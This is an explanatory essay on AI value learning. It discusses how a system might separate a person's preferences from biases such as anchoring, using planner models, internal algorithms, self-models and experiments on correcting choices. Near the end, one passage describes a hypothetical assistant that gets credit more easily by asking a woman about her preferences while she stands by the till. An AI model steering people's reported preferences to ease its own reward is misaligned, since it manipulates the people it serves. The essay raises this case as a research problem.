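This criticism is especially relevant to value learning, because participants learn the goal from the instructions. A program that predicts well without the goal may not contain anything like a planner. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the text left after Liu and Ding deleted the instructions could include the points people had won, which partly indicate the goal.

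Other critics question whether similar behaviour implies similar thinking. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models could match people about as well as Centaur on one well-known task after reading a description of its structure, without any special training. Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that this line of work leads to a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) accepts that predictions of behaviour may keep improving, but denies that they are a step towards a general theory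 of the mind.

If a future version met all these objections and predicted everyone perfectly, it would be a complete copy of the policy π, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes the system has. It could predict what the woman would bid for the chocolates after hearing any number, but the assistant would still not know whether to buy the box for £5.

In Shah and colleagues' experiment, one version of the system predicted behaviour well but inferred useless rewards. It learned the planner and the rewards together, without first imitating an optimal planner. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal person's moves, more than any other version, compared with 62.0 per cent for the version with known rewards. But the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 per cent for the version with known rewards.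 The figure was the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve people, which suggests that nearly everything the system learned about them was in the planner.

A good predictor may still make the first step easier. Centaur's developers used its predictions to find the gaps in an explicit model of how people choose between two products, and improved that model until it fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) had AI agents develop theories from experiments with 25 participants each, all simulated by Centaur, and then tested the theories on ten experiments with humans. A theory that passes such a test is a candidate for the planner p. To use it to infer what the woman wants for lunch, a system would still have to assume that she chooses in the canteen as people do in experiments, and that those people wanted what the instructions told them to want.

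## Looking at how the decision was made

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the system knows everything a person would ever do, but nothing about how she decides. The system therefore can't distinguish two women with the same policy, even if one compares two lunches and takes the doughnut because she likes it better, while the other grabs whatever is closest. Armstrong proposes using such differences. A system that could see how someone made a decision might be able to tell what she wanted, even if the decision alone didn't show it.

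Looking at how a decision was made means giving up *algorithmic equivalence*, the principle that two algorithms are the same if they always produce the same outputs from the same inputs. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* openly abandons this principle and imagines that the AI system has the person's code, a diagram of its parts or a brain scan. Armstrong acknowledges in *Three anchorings* that the proposal also conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays rather than what it is made of.

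### Why Alice calls

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the idea with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. She loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could have, given the cards she can see. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold and give up the hand.

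She may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

Two different algorithms could have led Alice to call. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards, which gives about 99.9 per cent if every pair is equally likely, and calls because this is above 50 per cent. If she used this algorithm, she expects to win and wants to win. The second ignores the cards and estimates her chance from Bob's manner. If the estimate is 20 per cent, for example, the algorithm calls because this is below 50 per cent. In that case, Alice expects to lose and wants to lose.

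The two algorithms agree on this hand, but not on every hand:

| Alice's cards | Bob's manner | Algorithm that reads the cards | Algorithm that reads Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Confident | Call | Call |
| Strong | Nervous | Call | Fold |
| Weak | Confident | Fold | Call |
| Weak | Nervous | Fold | Fold |

An observer could therefore tell them apart by watching a few more hands. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in practice, a human Alice would reveal her motive elsewhere, for example when she knew what Bob was holding. *Figuring out what Alice wants* replies that people rely on many assumptions to interpret those other situations. In principle, an agent could want Bob and still behave everywhere exactly like someone who wants money, and then only the inside of her algorithm could reveal her motive. So the poker hand shows how the method would work but doesn't require it.

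### The film and the chocolate bar

Armstrong's next model is closer to the anchoring problem. An agent watches a film scene and then says how much she would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version, somebody wonders what to pay for the bar and spins a wheel, which lands on either £0.01 or £100. In the other, somebody eats the bar and either finds nuts in it or doesn't. The agent offers £1 after seeing £0.01 or no nuts, and £3 after seeing £100 or nuts.

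The agent has two parts, a modeller and an assessor. Both receive the film and the question about the price. The modeller picks out what it treats as the key variables and sends them to the assessor. The assessor returns a price, which the modeller then outputs.

Armstrong describes two agents who make identical offers but whose modellers send different things:

| Agent | Scene | What the modeller sends | Offers | Verdict |
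|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wheel | The question | £1 or £3 | Bias |
| First | Nuts | The question, and whether the bar has nuts | £1 or £3 | Probably a preference |
| Second | Wheel | The question, and which price the wheel gave | £1 or £3 | Probably a preference |
| Second | Nuts | The question | £1 or £3 | Bias |

The verdicts follow from what Armstrong calls α, the *passed-variables assumption*. This is the assumption that factors are not part of the reward if they sway a decision without being passed on by the person's own model of the situation. The wheel changes the first agent's offer because the assessor has seen the film, but her modeller never passes on the wheel's price, so the assumption excludes that price from her reward function. Her modeller does pass on the fact about nuts, so that fact can stay in.

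For the second agent, the verdicts are reversed. She values the wheel's price, and the nuts affect her offer by mistake. Armstrong accepts this result, though he wouldn't call such an agent human. *Humans interpreting humans* describes her preferences as senseless if we think of her as a person.

The assumption excludes variables that the modeller doesn't send, but it doesn't guarantee that the others belong in the reward function, hence the "probably" in the table. A customer might pass the £100 on because she takes it as a clue that the bar is an expensive brand. She cares about the chocolate, not the wheel, but the assumption gives the system no reason to remove the wheel from her reward function.

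Identifying a bias also doesn't establish the right price. Once the system has excluded the wheel, it can conclude that the £2 difference between the first agent's offers isn't a preference, but it can't determine whether the bar is worth £1 to her, £3 or something in between. It could use the price she would offer without seeing any film, but that would be a further assumption.

### A message that may change nothing

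The assessor sees the film whatever the modeller sends, so it could reach £1 or £3 in the nuts scene even if the modeller sent only the question. If the rest of the message were cut and every offer stayed the same, the agent's taste for nuts would become a bias under the passed-variables assumption. It seems odd that what she wants should depend on a message that has no effect on what she does.

A commenter on *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* raises the related objection that people may feel two internal arrangements are different only because they expect them to produce different behaviour somewhere. A customer whose model includes nuts could presumably mention them, or look for a nutty bar in another shop. If so, an observer could detect the arrangement from the customer's behaviour. If no behaviour ever differed, it isn't obvious why anyone should care about the arrangement.

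The reply in the thread is that such differences are easy to detect in small, clean algorithms but much harder to detect in ones with a few stray connections. A superintelligent system that could examine every hypothetical situation might gain nothing from looking inside. Real systems might gain a lot from combining behaviour with brain structure and scans. This is a sensible practical argument, but it treats the inside of the algorithm as a short cut to information about behaviour, all of which Theorem 1 already assumes the system has. The rest of the method's ability to tell biases from preferences comes from the passed-variables assumption. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* acknowledges that the no-free-lunch result applies to algorithms as it did to planners, so the method still needs a normative assumption, though hopefully a light one.

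The same post applies a different assumption to anchoring. In its example, a person values an object by averaging three numbers, which represent how much she needs it, how she feels on seeing it, and how it compares with similar objects. Suppose each is 3, so she offers £3. Hearing a random high number then raises one of them to 6, and her offer rises to £4. The offer would be the same whichever number rose, but whether the change looks like an error or a preference depends on which one it was. A random number has no bearing on what she needs or what similar objects are worth, so an effect on either looks like an error. An effect on her feelings is weak evidence of a preference, because it is at least plausible that something she has just heard would affect how she feels, as a scream certainly would.

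The two assumptions can conflict. If the wheel's price causes a feeling in the assessor, and the modeller never sends that price, the effect is a bias under the passed-variables assumption but may be a preference under the other. Even with a complete diagram of the decision, a system could still need somebody to choose between the assumptions.

### Three grades of access

Both assumptions also require labels for the parts of the agent's algorithm. Armstrong distinguishes three grades of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, the system can put the agent in any situation and observe what it does. With *white-box* access, it can also follow the algorithm step by step, but the parts are unlabelled. With *structured white-box* access, the parts also have labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

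Even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour doesn't identify its algorithm, because many algorithms produce the same behaviour. Favouring simple algorithms helps a good deal in choosing between them. But the parts of a single algorithm can also be labelled in many ways, and simplicity again fails to identify the right labels. If the only requirement is that beliefs and preferences both feed into an action selector, we could label just a pair of wires "beliefs" and "preferences" and everything else "action selector". This is almost exactly the indifferent planner. Labelling nearly everything "preferences" instead gives the greedy planner or its negative.

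Stricter definitions rule out some of these labellings. For example, people's preferences normally change more slowly than their beliefs, so a part that changes with every observation is unlikely to contain preferences. Armstrong hopes that a few such requirements will be enough, but he leaves open the possibility that preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a long list of examples would fail to separate them. Either way, people have to supply the requirements, because a system can't learn them from observation alone.

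Simplicity might help more than this, because programs are often shorter when they keep separate functions in separate parts. For example, if a description of two hockey teams keeps each team's goal separate from its style of play, only the goal has to change when the teams switch ends. A system might therefore separate preferences from everything else because doing so is useful. Armstrong doubts that the most compact division will match the one people have in mind, but he thinks the question needs empirical research. Preferences also might not correspond to any part of the algorithm, and might instead be a summary that an observer calculates from many parts.

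### Whether the labels are right

The poker example depends on *symbol grounding*, the difficulty of connecting an internal symbol to what it stands for. The second algorithm computes a number that falls when Bob looks confident, and calls when the number is low. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she is trying to lose. But *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* points out that she may think Bob is a bluffer who looks confident when his cards are poor. A low number would then mean that Bob's hand is weak, and she would be calling in order to win. Changing the number's label therefore reverses the reward function, even though the code and the behaviour stay the same.

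How the algorithm learns could provide evidence about the label. Suppose Bob looks confident and then reveals good cards, and the algorithm afterwards produces a lower number whenever he looks like that. This would support reading the number as Alice's chance of winning, as would the number rising when her own cards are better.

Armstrong offers a general test in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. Within a given set of environments, an internal variable is a symbol for something in the world if knowing the variable allows good predictions of that thing. The set of environments matters because a neural network that has seen only black cats and white dogs may have a variable that predicts "cat" and "black" equally well, and neither label is better until the network sees a white cat. The film example has the same problem. A variable labelled "the bar has nuts" might only record "somebody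 in the film ate nuts", and the two would differ only if the bar on sale was different from the one on screen.

Prediction alone is too weak a test, however, because almost any internal variable will match something. *Finding the variables* gives the example of a waterfall near a guard who is looking for intruders. Someone could list every state the waterfall was in when the guard's variable was on, and define a property of the waterfall as being in one of those states. The property would match the variable perfectly, but only because the list was built from the variable. The post therefore requires whatever the variable matches outside the guard to have a simple definition that makes sense without reference to the guard.

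Biases create a further difficulty because a biased part of the mind may be a poor predictor of what it is supposed to represent. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to point Alice to "dolphin". She chooses "New York", a coastal city, because her map of his associations puts it closer to "aquatic". Suppose the map also gets worse with every round. By the learning test, it might be labelled "the opposite of Bob's associations", and Alice would then seem to be losing on purpose. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests looking at what the map is connected to. If it is part of a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, it is more reasonable to conclude that she is trying to understand him and failing.

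### From programs to brains

Alice's algorithms have named variables because somebody wrote them that way. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong observes that people often build partial models of real or imagined situations and mark some outcomes in them as better or worse. He proposes that a system look for these models and marks in the brain, though they are less tidy than named variables.

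A critic in the discussion objects that the system would have to know whose marks they were. If Alice has a model of Bob, her brain also contains a version of his likes and dislikes, and a system that counted them as hers would get her preferences wrong. The critic also complains that Armstrong names no technique for finding such models, and predicts that most neuroscientists would say their methods aren't good enough and won't be within ten years. Even so, the critic is more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values.

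Armstrong admits he may have been glib about neuroscience, and for now places this use of it towards the "science fiction" end. He is still fairly sure that it could establish the more modest claim that people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* notes that researchers have already divided parts of the brain into functional modules. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* adds that functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, can show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts. Neither comes close to showing that a brain has a modeller and an assessor, or which variables pass between them. The posts apply the method only to invented algorithms.

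### Kindness that nobody notices

The passed-variables assumption might fail even with a perfect brain scan, because people's values can affect them without appearing in their model of the situation. Suppose a customer offers £3 for a chocolate bar instead of £1 when the seller looks cold and tired. She doesn't notice that his face has affected her, and her modeller sends only the question about the price, so under the assumption, her kindness counts as a bias.

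It gives the same result if she offers less because of the seller's accent, again without noticing, or because the bar was lying next to a dirty cloth and slightly disgusted her. Many people would want an assistant to preserve the kindness and remove the prejudice, and they might disagree about the disgust. The pattern of messages is the same in all three cases, so they can't be basing these judgments on it.

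The verdict may also depend on where someone draws the boundary of the modeller. *Finding the variables* describes a person who has an accurate gut instinct about who is trustworthy but barely uses it consciously. According to the post, it is hard to decide whether the instinct is a variable in its own right or just an input to a poorer conscious estimate. If the modeller includes only conscious thought, the instinct is outside it, and its effect on a price would count as a bias under the assumption. If the modeller is larger, the instinct might be one of the variables it sends.

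Armstrong's view of reflexes suggests a possible fix. He doesn't think reflexes embody values, but he does take into account people's attitudes towards their own reflexes. By the same reasoning, the customer's kindness could be included in her reward function again if she would be glad to learn of it. Whether she would be glad depends on her model of herself as well as her model of the chocolate.

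## Asking what the person would correct

Milk chocolate is worth £5 to a woman, but she bids £6 for it after hearing a high random number. If an assistant told her that hearing the number had raised her bid, she might ask it to lower the bid to £5, or she might say that £6 was fine. Many people would treat her answer as the test of whether she was biased, because they think of a bias as an influence that the person would disown if she knew about it.

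### Hiding the number from herself

A later instalment of *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* bases this test on the person's model of herself. Suppose that in the morning she predicts her afternoon bid. She says £5, because it doesn't occur to her that hearing a random number could affect it. She then hears a high number and bids £6. Armstrong suggests that we could justifiably treat the prediction as the correct model of her values, and the extra £1 as a bias.

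A mistaken prediction is weak evidence of bias, however, because people also fail to predict the effects of things they care about. A person might forget how much she likes nuts, or not expect to pay more to a seller who looks cold and tired. These mistakes show only that she doesn't know herself very well.

Armstrong then lets her arrange in the morning not to see the number in the afternoon. She does this only on days when she knows how the number would affect her bid. This is better evidence of a bias because she is acting to prevent an effect she knows about, so she can't simply have overlooked the number.

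Armstrong uses these examples to support defining a person's reward function as the one she models herself as having. The definition assumes that people have some idea of which parts of their behaviour express their values and which are biases. That makes it a normative assumption, but he argues that it has a philosophical justification and isn't just a device for getting the right answer about anchoring. He leaves open how a system could discover someone's self-model, and what it should do if the model contains errors or contradictions.

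Blocking the number doesn't by itself show whether a person is biased. The woman who was paid to guess a price answered £24 instead of £20 after seeing the number 60. If she was anchored, the number cost her 4² = 16 pence in lost pay, so she should be willing to pay up to 16p not to see it. But if naming a price far from the number bothered her, she lost 16p in pay and also suffered discomfort equivalent to losing 36²/9 = 144p. She should then be willing to pay up to £1.60 not to see the number, even though she has no bias. To distinguish these cases, a system would need information about whether she thinks the discomfort matters.

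The definition also has to specify which of a person's self-models counts when their views change during the day. Beth, who took the long way round to avoid a doughnut shop, was protecting her plan from her later self. At the shop door, she might have called the plan fussy and said the doughnut was what she really wanted. Treating her detour as a correction gives her earlier view priority over her later one, and the earlier view can't itself justify that priority.

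### Three economists' tests and a box of chocolates

Economists need to separate mistakes from preferences when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) separate the options from the *frame*, the features that may affect a choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the frame. If choices conflict between frames, the analyst can discard those made in frames where other evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options.

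In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) look for beliefs that are demonstrably false. Suppose a gambler sees a fair coin land heads three times and then accepts poor odds on tails. His bet suggests that he thinks tails is due. An economist who knows about this belief can work out what he was trying to achieve, instead of treating the bet as a sign that he likes losing money.

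The third test is Thaler and Sunstein's standard of full information, unlimited thinking power and complete self-control.

The table applies these tests and Armstrong's to his three chocolate cases. In each case, a customer pays $10 or $15 depending on one detail.

| Test | Random number | Rude vendor | Delicious or disgusting batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's self-model | Bias, if she disowns the number's effect | Depends on how she sees her own reaction | Preference |
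| Bernheim and Rangel | Value somewhere from $10 to $15 | Depends on whether the analyst counts manners as part of the purchase | Preference |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | Bias only if the number gave her a false belief | Bias only if she wrongly thinks the chocolates are worse | Preference |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Probably a bias | Unclear | Preference, unless she lacks self-control |

The economists' tests are less conclusive about the random number than most people's judgments. Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, it is clear that the customer should buy the chocolates at $9 and should not at $16, but there is no answer at $12 unless the analyst has grounds for discarding one of the frames. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's test, paying more is not a mistake if she knows that the number is random and has no false belief about the chocolates.

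Armstrong's test works best on the case of the rude vendor. One customer may be proud of refusing to reward bad manners, while another is annoyed with herself for caring. The test classifies the first customer's reaction as a preference and the second's as a bias. That seems right, and an analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether manners matter.

### Savage's second thoughts

In May 1952, the American statistician Leonard Savage went to a conference in Paris to present a theory of rational choice. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. After thinking about it, he changed his answers and later wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

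The axiom was the *sure-thing principle*, which requires that a choice between two gambles must not depend on outcomes they share. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets. The safe gamble pays £12 on tickets 1 to 25. The risky gamble pays £16 on tickets 1 to 20 and nothing on tickets 21 to 25. On the other 75 tickets, both gambles pay £12 in one version of the problem and nothing in the other. The principle allows a person to choose the safe gamble in both versions or the risky gamble in both, but not to switch.

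In Allais's pattern, a person chooses the safe gamble when it guarantees £12, but the risky one when both gambles will most likely pay nothing. A system observing this could infer that the person made a mistake about probability or that they really value certainty.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tried to settle the matter by having 29 people make choices like these, read an argument against their choices, and choose again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern afterwards. But the group was small, and the choices were hypothetical.

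Two economists later repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 people who had broken the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's argument. The number of people breaking it rose from 60 to 61. Testing only Savage's argument would have made about half of the original violations look like mistakes.

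### Revising the choice or the rule

In that design, the experimenter supplies the argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead confronted people with conflicts between their own decisions. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, first saw six axioms of rational choice drawn as simple diagrams. For each axiom, they decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make the choice themselves.

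They then made 33 choices between gambles, many of them selected because earlier participants had broken the axioms on them. For example, someone might choose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over both a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but switch to the $6 gamble when the $7 one was removed.

Finally, the participants saw each case where they had broken a rule they had selected. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do nothing. Any of their decisions, original or revised, could determine their pay.

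On average, about 85 per cent of participants selected each axiom as a rule they wanted to follow. They then broke the axioms they had selected 30 per cent of the time, about as often as people who hadn't selected them (24 per cent). The table shows what they did about these conflicts. It leaves out a few other responses, such as changing choices in a way that still broke the rule.

| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Did nothing |
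|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Making the same choice whenever the same two gambles come up | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Not switching when a rejected option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Choosing A over C after choosing A over B and B over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Not switching when a part shared by both gambles changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
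| Independence | Not switching when both gambles are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Choosing the gamble with the better chance of exceeding any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the six | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The opposites in the last row were deliberately silly rules, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck included them to check whether people would follow any rule they were given. Only about 10 per cent of participants selected them, and those who did were more likely to drop the rule than to change their choices.

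Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as choices that people themselves regarded as mistakes. They do not claim that all violations are mistakes, and their follow-up experiment supports that caution. It tested the independence axiom and its opposite with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite at the same rate. If people revise just as readily to follow a silly rule, their revisions are poor evidence that their earlier choices were mistakes.

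Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data without assuming that one person's answers were independent. They confirmed that, overall, people revised more towards the axioms than towards their opposites. When they tested each axiom separately, the difference was statistically significant only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Some of the other comparisons had little chance of detecting a difference. For example, there were only 7 conflicts with the opposite of consistency.

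They also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, participants who had broken the axiom after selecting it corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect replicated but was much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were about 71 and 17 per cent. About half of the new participants had selected the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood what they were choosing.

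Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the results on independence. People may reject the axiom, or it may be too complicated for them to see how they have broken it, even when somebody shows them. In both cases, a customer who is shown the conflict changes nothing, but the assistant should respond differently. If she rejects the axiom, the assistant should leave her choices alone, and if she doesn't understand it, she might thank the assistant for correcting them.

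### The same test with a different presentation

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure had favoured the axioms. The silly rules may have made the real ones look good by comparison, and the participants saw no reason why anyone might want to break them. So Herweg and colleagues dropped the silly rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". They let participants review all their choices about an axiom together, including those that had obeyed it. They also chose gambles that gave people a possible reason to break the axioms, such as these two:

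| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30. Gamble 1 has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9, and Gamble 2 has a 38 per cent chance, so the dominance axiom requires Gamble 1. But someone who takes Gamble 1 might end up with nothing and see that she would have won €30 with Gamble 2. If she chooses Gamble 2 to avoid that regret, she has given up a little money for something she cares about. In an earlier experiment with the same gambles at a third of the stakes, 42 per cent of 90 people chose Gamble 2.

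The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms. Far fewer people wanted the axioms to choose for them than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. For branch independence, 40 per cent did, compared with 82 per cent in the earlier experiment.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up selecting the axiom and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she kept breaking the axiom and ended up not selecting it. Of 948 person-axiom pairs, about 240 fitted one of these descriptions, and roughly 70 per cent of those were intentional. Dominance was the exception, with about as many mistakes as intentional violations.

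The result does not directly contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because the gambles and the method of counting also differed. Herweg and colleagues also set aside about 15 per cent of the combinations as hard to interpret, including those in which people still wanted the axiom and still broke it. Because they changed several things at once, it is hard to tell which mattered. The layout probably wasn't responsible, because about half the participants saw the gambles as lists instead of in a grid and behaved much the same.

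The disagreement is still a problem for anyone who hopes that a system can just ask people what they would correct. An assistant that used Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure would conclude that most violations of transitivity were mistakes. If it used Herweg and colleagues' procedure, it would more often conclude that people meant them. Its designers would have to decide which procedure questions people more fairly, and they couldn't settle that from the participants' answers alone.

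One possible improvement is to present the arguments on both sides. In a related experiment on the sure-thing principle, people were about as likely to switch after reading both arguments as after reading only the one against their choice. This suggests that they weren't simply obeying the experimenter. Tiredness is another problem. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in which people paid $1 to make a choice themselves, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 65 per cent at the last.

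These experiments also don't apply directly to anchoring. They detect a problem when someone's choices conflict with a rule she has accepted, but most students in the digits experiment would have seen no conflict. Someone would have to show each student what he would have bid with different digits, because he can't observe that himself.

### Whether there is a rational person inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make a more basic objection. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell distorts the agent's consistent preferences, and the economist tries to recover them by removing the distortion. Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence for such an agent. Psychology explains choices by processes that respond to context,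 and those explanations don't imply that a consistent set of preferences lies underneath.

They imagine a cafeteria customer who reasons flawlessly but whose choice still depends on how the food is displayed. By the same argument, the woman in the canteen could know everything about doughnuts and salads, have unlimited attention and never make an error of logic, and still find the doughnut more appealing when it is next to the till. Logic doesn't require her to feel the same about it wherever it sits on the counter. If so, Thaler and Sunstein's standard gives different answers depending on where the doughnut is. Blaming the difference on a lack of self-control would bring back the circularity in their definition.

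A defender of the correction test can reply that the test doesn't require an inner agent. Savage may have had no settled preference between Allais's gambles until he thought about them. He could still adopt a rule, decide that it mattered more to him than his first answers, and ask others to treat him accordingly. Armstrong's definition likewise requires only that people have a model of themselves, which doesn't have to describe a perfectly rational person.

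This reply seems right, but it changes what the test achieves. If the question partly creates a person's answer, the system can't justify a leading question as merely uncovering what was already there. Asking the woman about doughnuts when she is at her desk and when she is at the till may produce two different self-models, both sincere.

### Answers that do not settle

A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of a philosopher who uses heroin. The philosopher might keep changing their mind about whether the drug serves their real preferences, after introspection, philosophical argument or looking at brain scans, even if the experience of taking it stays the same. They may never know whether they have finished thinking. A system could try to predict the view they would reach after reflecting for a very long time, but the commenter points out that the philosopher might never settle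 on one, and that there may be no fact about whether some drives are values or biases.

Armstrong agrees that the question is indeterminate in principle, but thinks people can make good judgements in practice. That is plausible for the influence of a random number, because few people would defend it, whenever they were asked. His view is less reassuring for heroin, where a wrong answer would do far more harm.

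More reflection might not favour the textbook rules either. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. This is only a correlation, but it gives little support to the idea that everyone would accept the axiom if they thought harder.

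Armstrong also connects changes of mind with the problem of a learner that can influence its own learning process. Suppose an assistant gets credit for satisfying whatever preferences the woman reports, and doughnuts are easier to supply than salads. It could get credit more easily by asking her what she wants while she is standing next to the till. It wouldn't have to lie to her, and her answer would be honest.

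The correction test is least useful when people don't notice the influence at all. On days when the bidder is unaware of the number's effect, she doesn't block it. Armstrong's model addresses this by also including days when she is aware, but many people may never have such a day. An assistant could tell her that the number added £1 to her bid, but it would have to work that out without her help, and she might not believe it. People are generally quicker to see a bias in somebody else than in themselves, so asking her friends may help.

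## How people judge that someone is being irrational

A friend hears the auctioneer mention a high random number, then hears the woman bid £6 for her chocolate, and concludes that the number biased her bid. The friend has only the woman's behaviour to go on. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as well as machines, so the friend must be adding assumptions to what she heard. Psychologists have worked out fairly precisely what some of those assumptions might be.

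### Working back from a route to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people interpret an action by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer assumes that the other person will take a roughly efficient route to her goal, then asks which goal would make her actions likely. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

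P(actions | goal, environment) comes from the planner, which applies noisy rationality to whole routes. P(goal | environment) is the prior, or what the observer expects the person to want before she moves.

Suppose a woman leaves her office to buy lunch, and a wall with a gap in it crosses the courtyard. The salad bar is 10 steps away if she walks round the wall and 12 if she goes through the gap. The doughnut shop is 10 steps away through the gap and 12 round the wall. If each step costs 1 and the rationality parameter is 1, someone going to the salad bar walks round the wall with probability

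1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88,

and someone going to the doughnut shop does so with probability 0.12.

She walks round the wall. An observer who thought the two goals equally likely should now be 88 per cent sure that she wants salad. An observer who knows that she visits the doughnut shop three times as often as she goes for salad should be about 71 per cent sure, because the odds are (0.88 / 0.12) × (1/3), or about 2.5 to 1. If the wall had no gap, she would have to walk round it either way, and an observer would learn nothing about her goal from her route.

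Baker and colleagues tested this with animated mazes, telling people that the moving dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each of three marked goals was while the dot was still moving. In the second, another 16 saw a whole route and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four routes and predicted the alien's route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgements and four models of the observer.

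| What the observer assumes | During the route | Looking back | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the last step pointed to | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule of thumb in the last row did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments. It did worse when the latest step was ambiguous, because people still used the earlier part of the route and rated a goal lower if the dot had passed up a shortcut to it, as in the courtyard.

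Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs the other way. An observer who can imagine only one fixed goal has to call her erratic. An observer who can imagine more goals might think she has changed her mind, or has posted a letter and is off to her next errand. In their first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with a rationality parameter of 0.5 (higher values mean more rational behaviour), while the models with changing goals and with stops on the way fitted best at 2.0 and 2.5. So the same routes look less irrational to an observer who can think of more reasons for them.

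Baker and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, so an observer could explain away every mistake by adding another stop to the goal for each detour. Their model observer guards against this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability. Simplicity helps more here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the observer assumes a fixed planner and only has to choose between goals.

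### Sensible people with ordinary tastes

Philosophers had already argued that nobody could understand anyone else without some assumption like this. Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The sentences the speaker accepts depend on what her words mean and what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson proposed a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that she is mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and works out the meanings from there.

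Daniel Dennett applied a similar principle to action. As Baker and colleagues summarise it, people expect others to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. Liu and Spelke (2016) note that psychologists have also long proposed this as a key principle of how people understand one another.

Davidson's interpreter has to separate meaning from belief, just as a value-learning system has to separate reward from planner. He argued that an interpreter can't get started without assuming charity, and he didn't present charity as a discovery about how rational people are. This gives a reason to reject the anti-greedy pair, in which the woman hates everything she does, because an interpreter who accepted it would have no grounds for attributing any desires to her.

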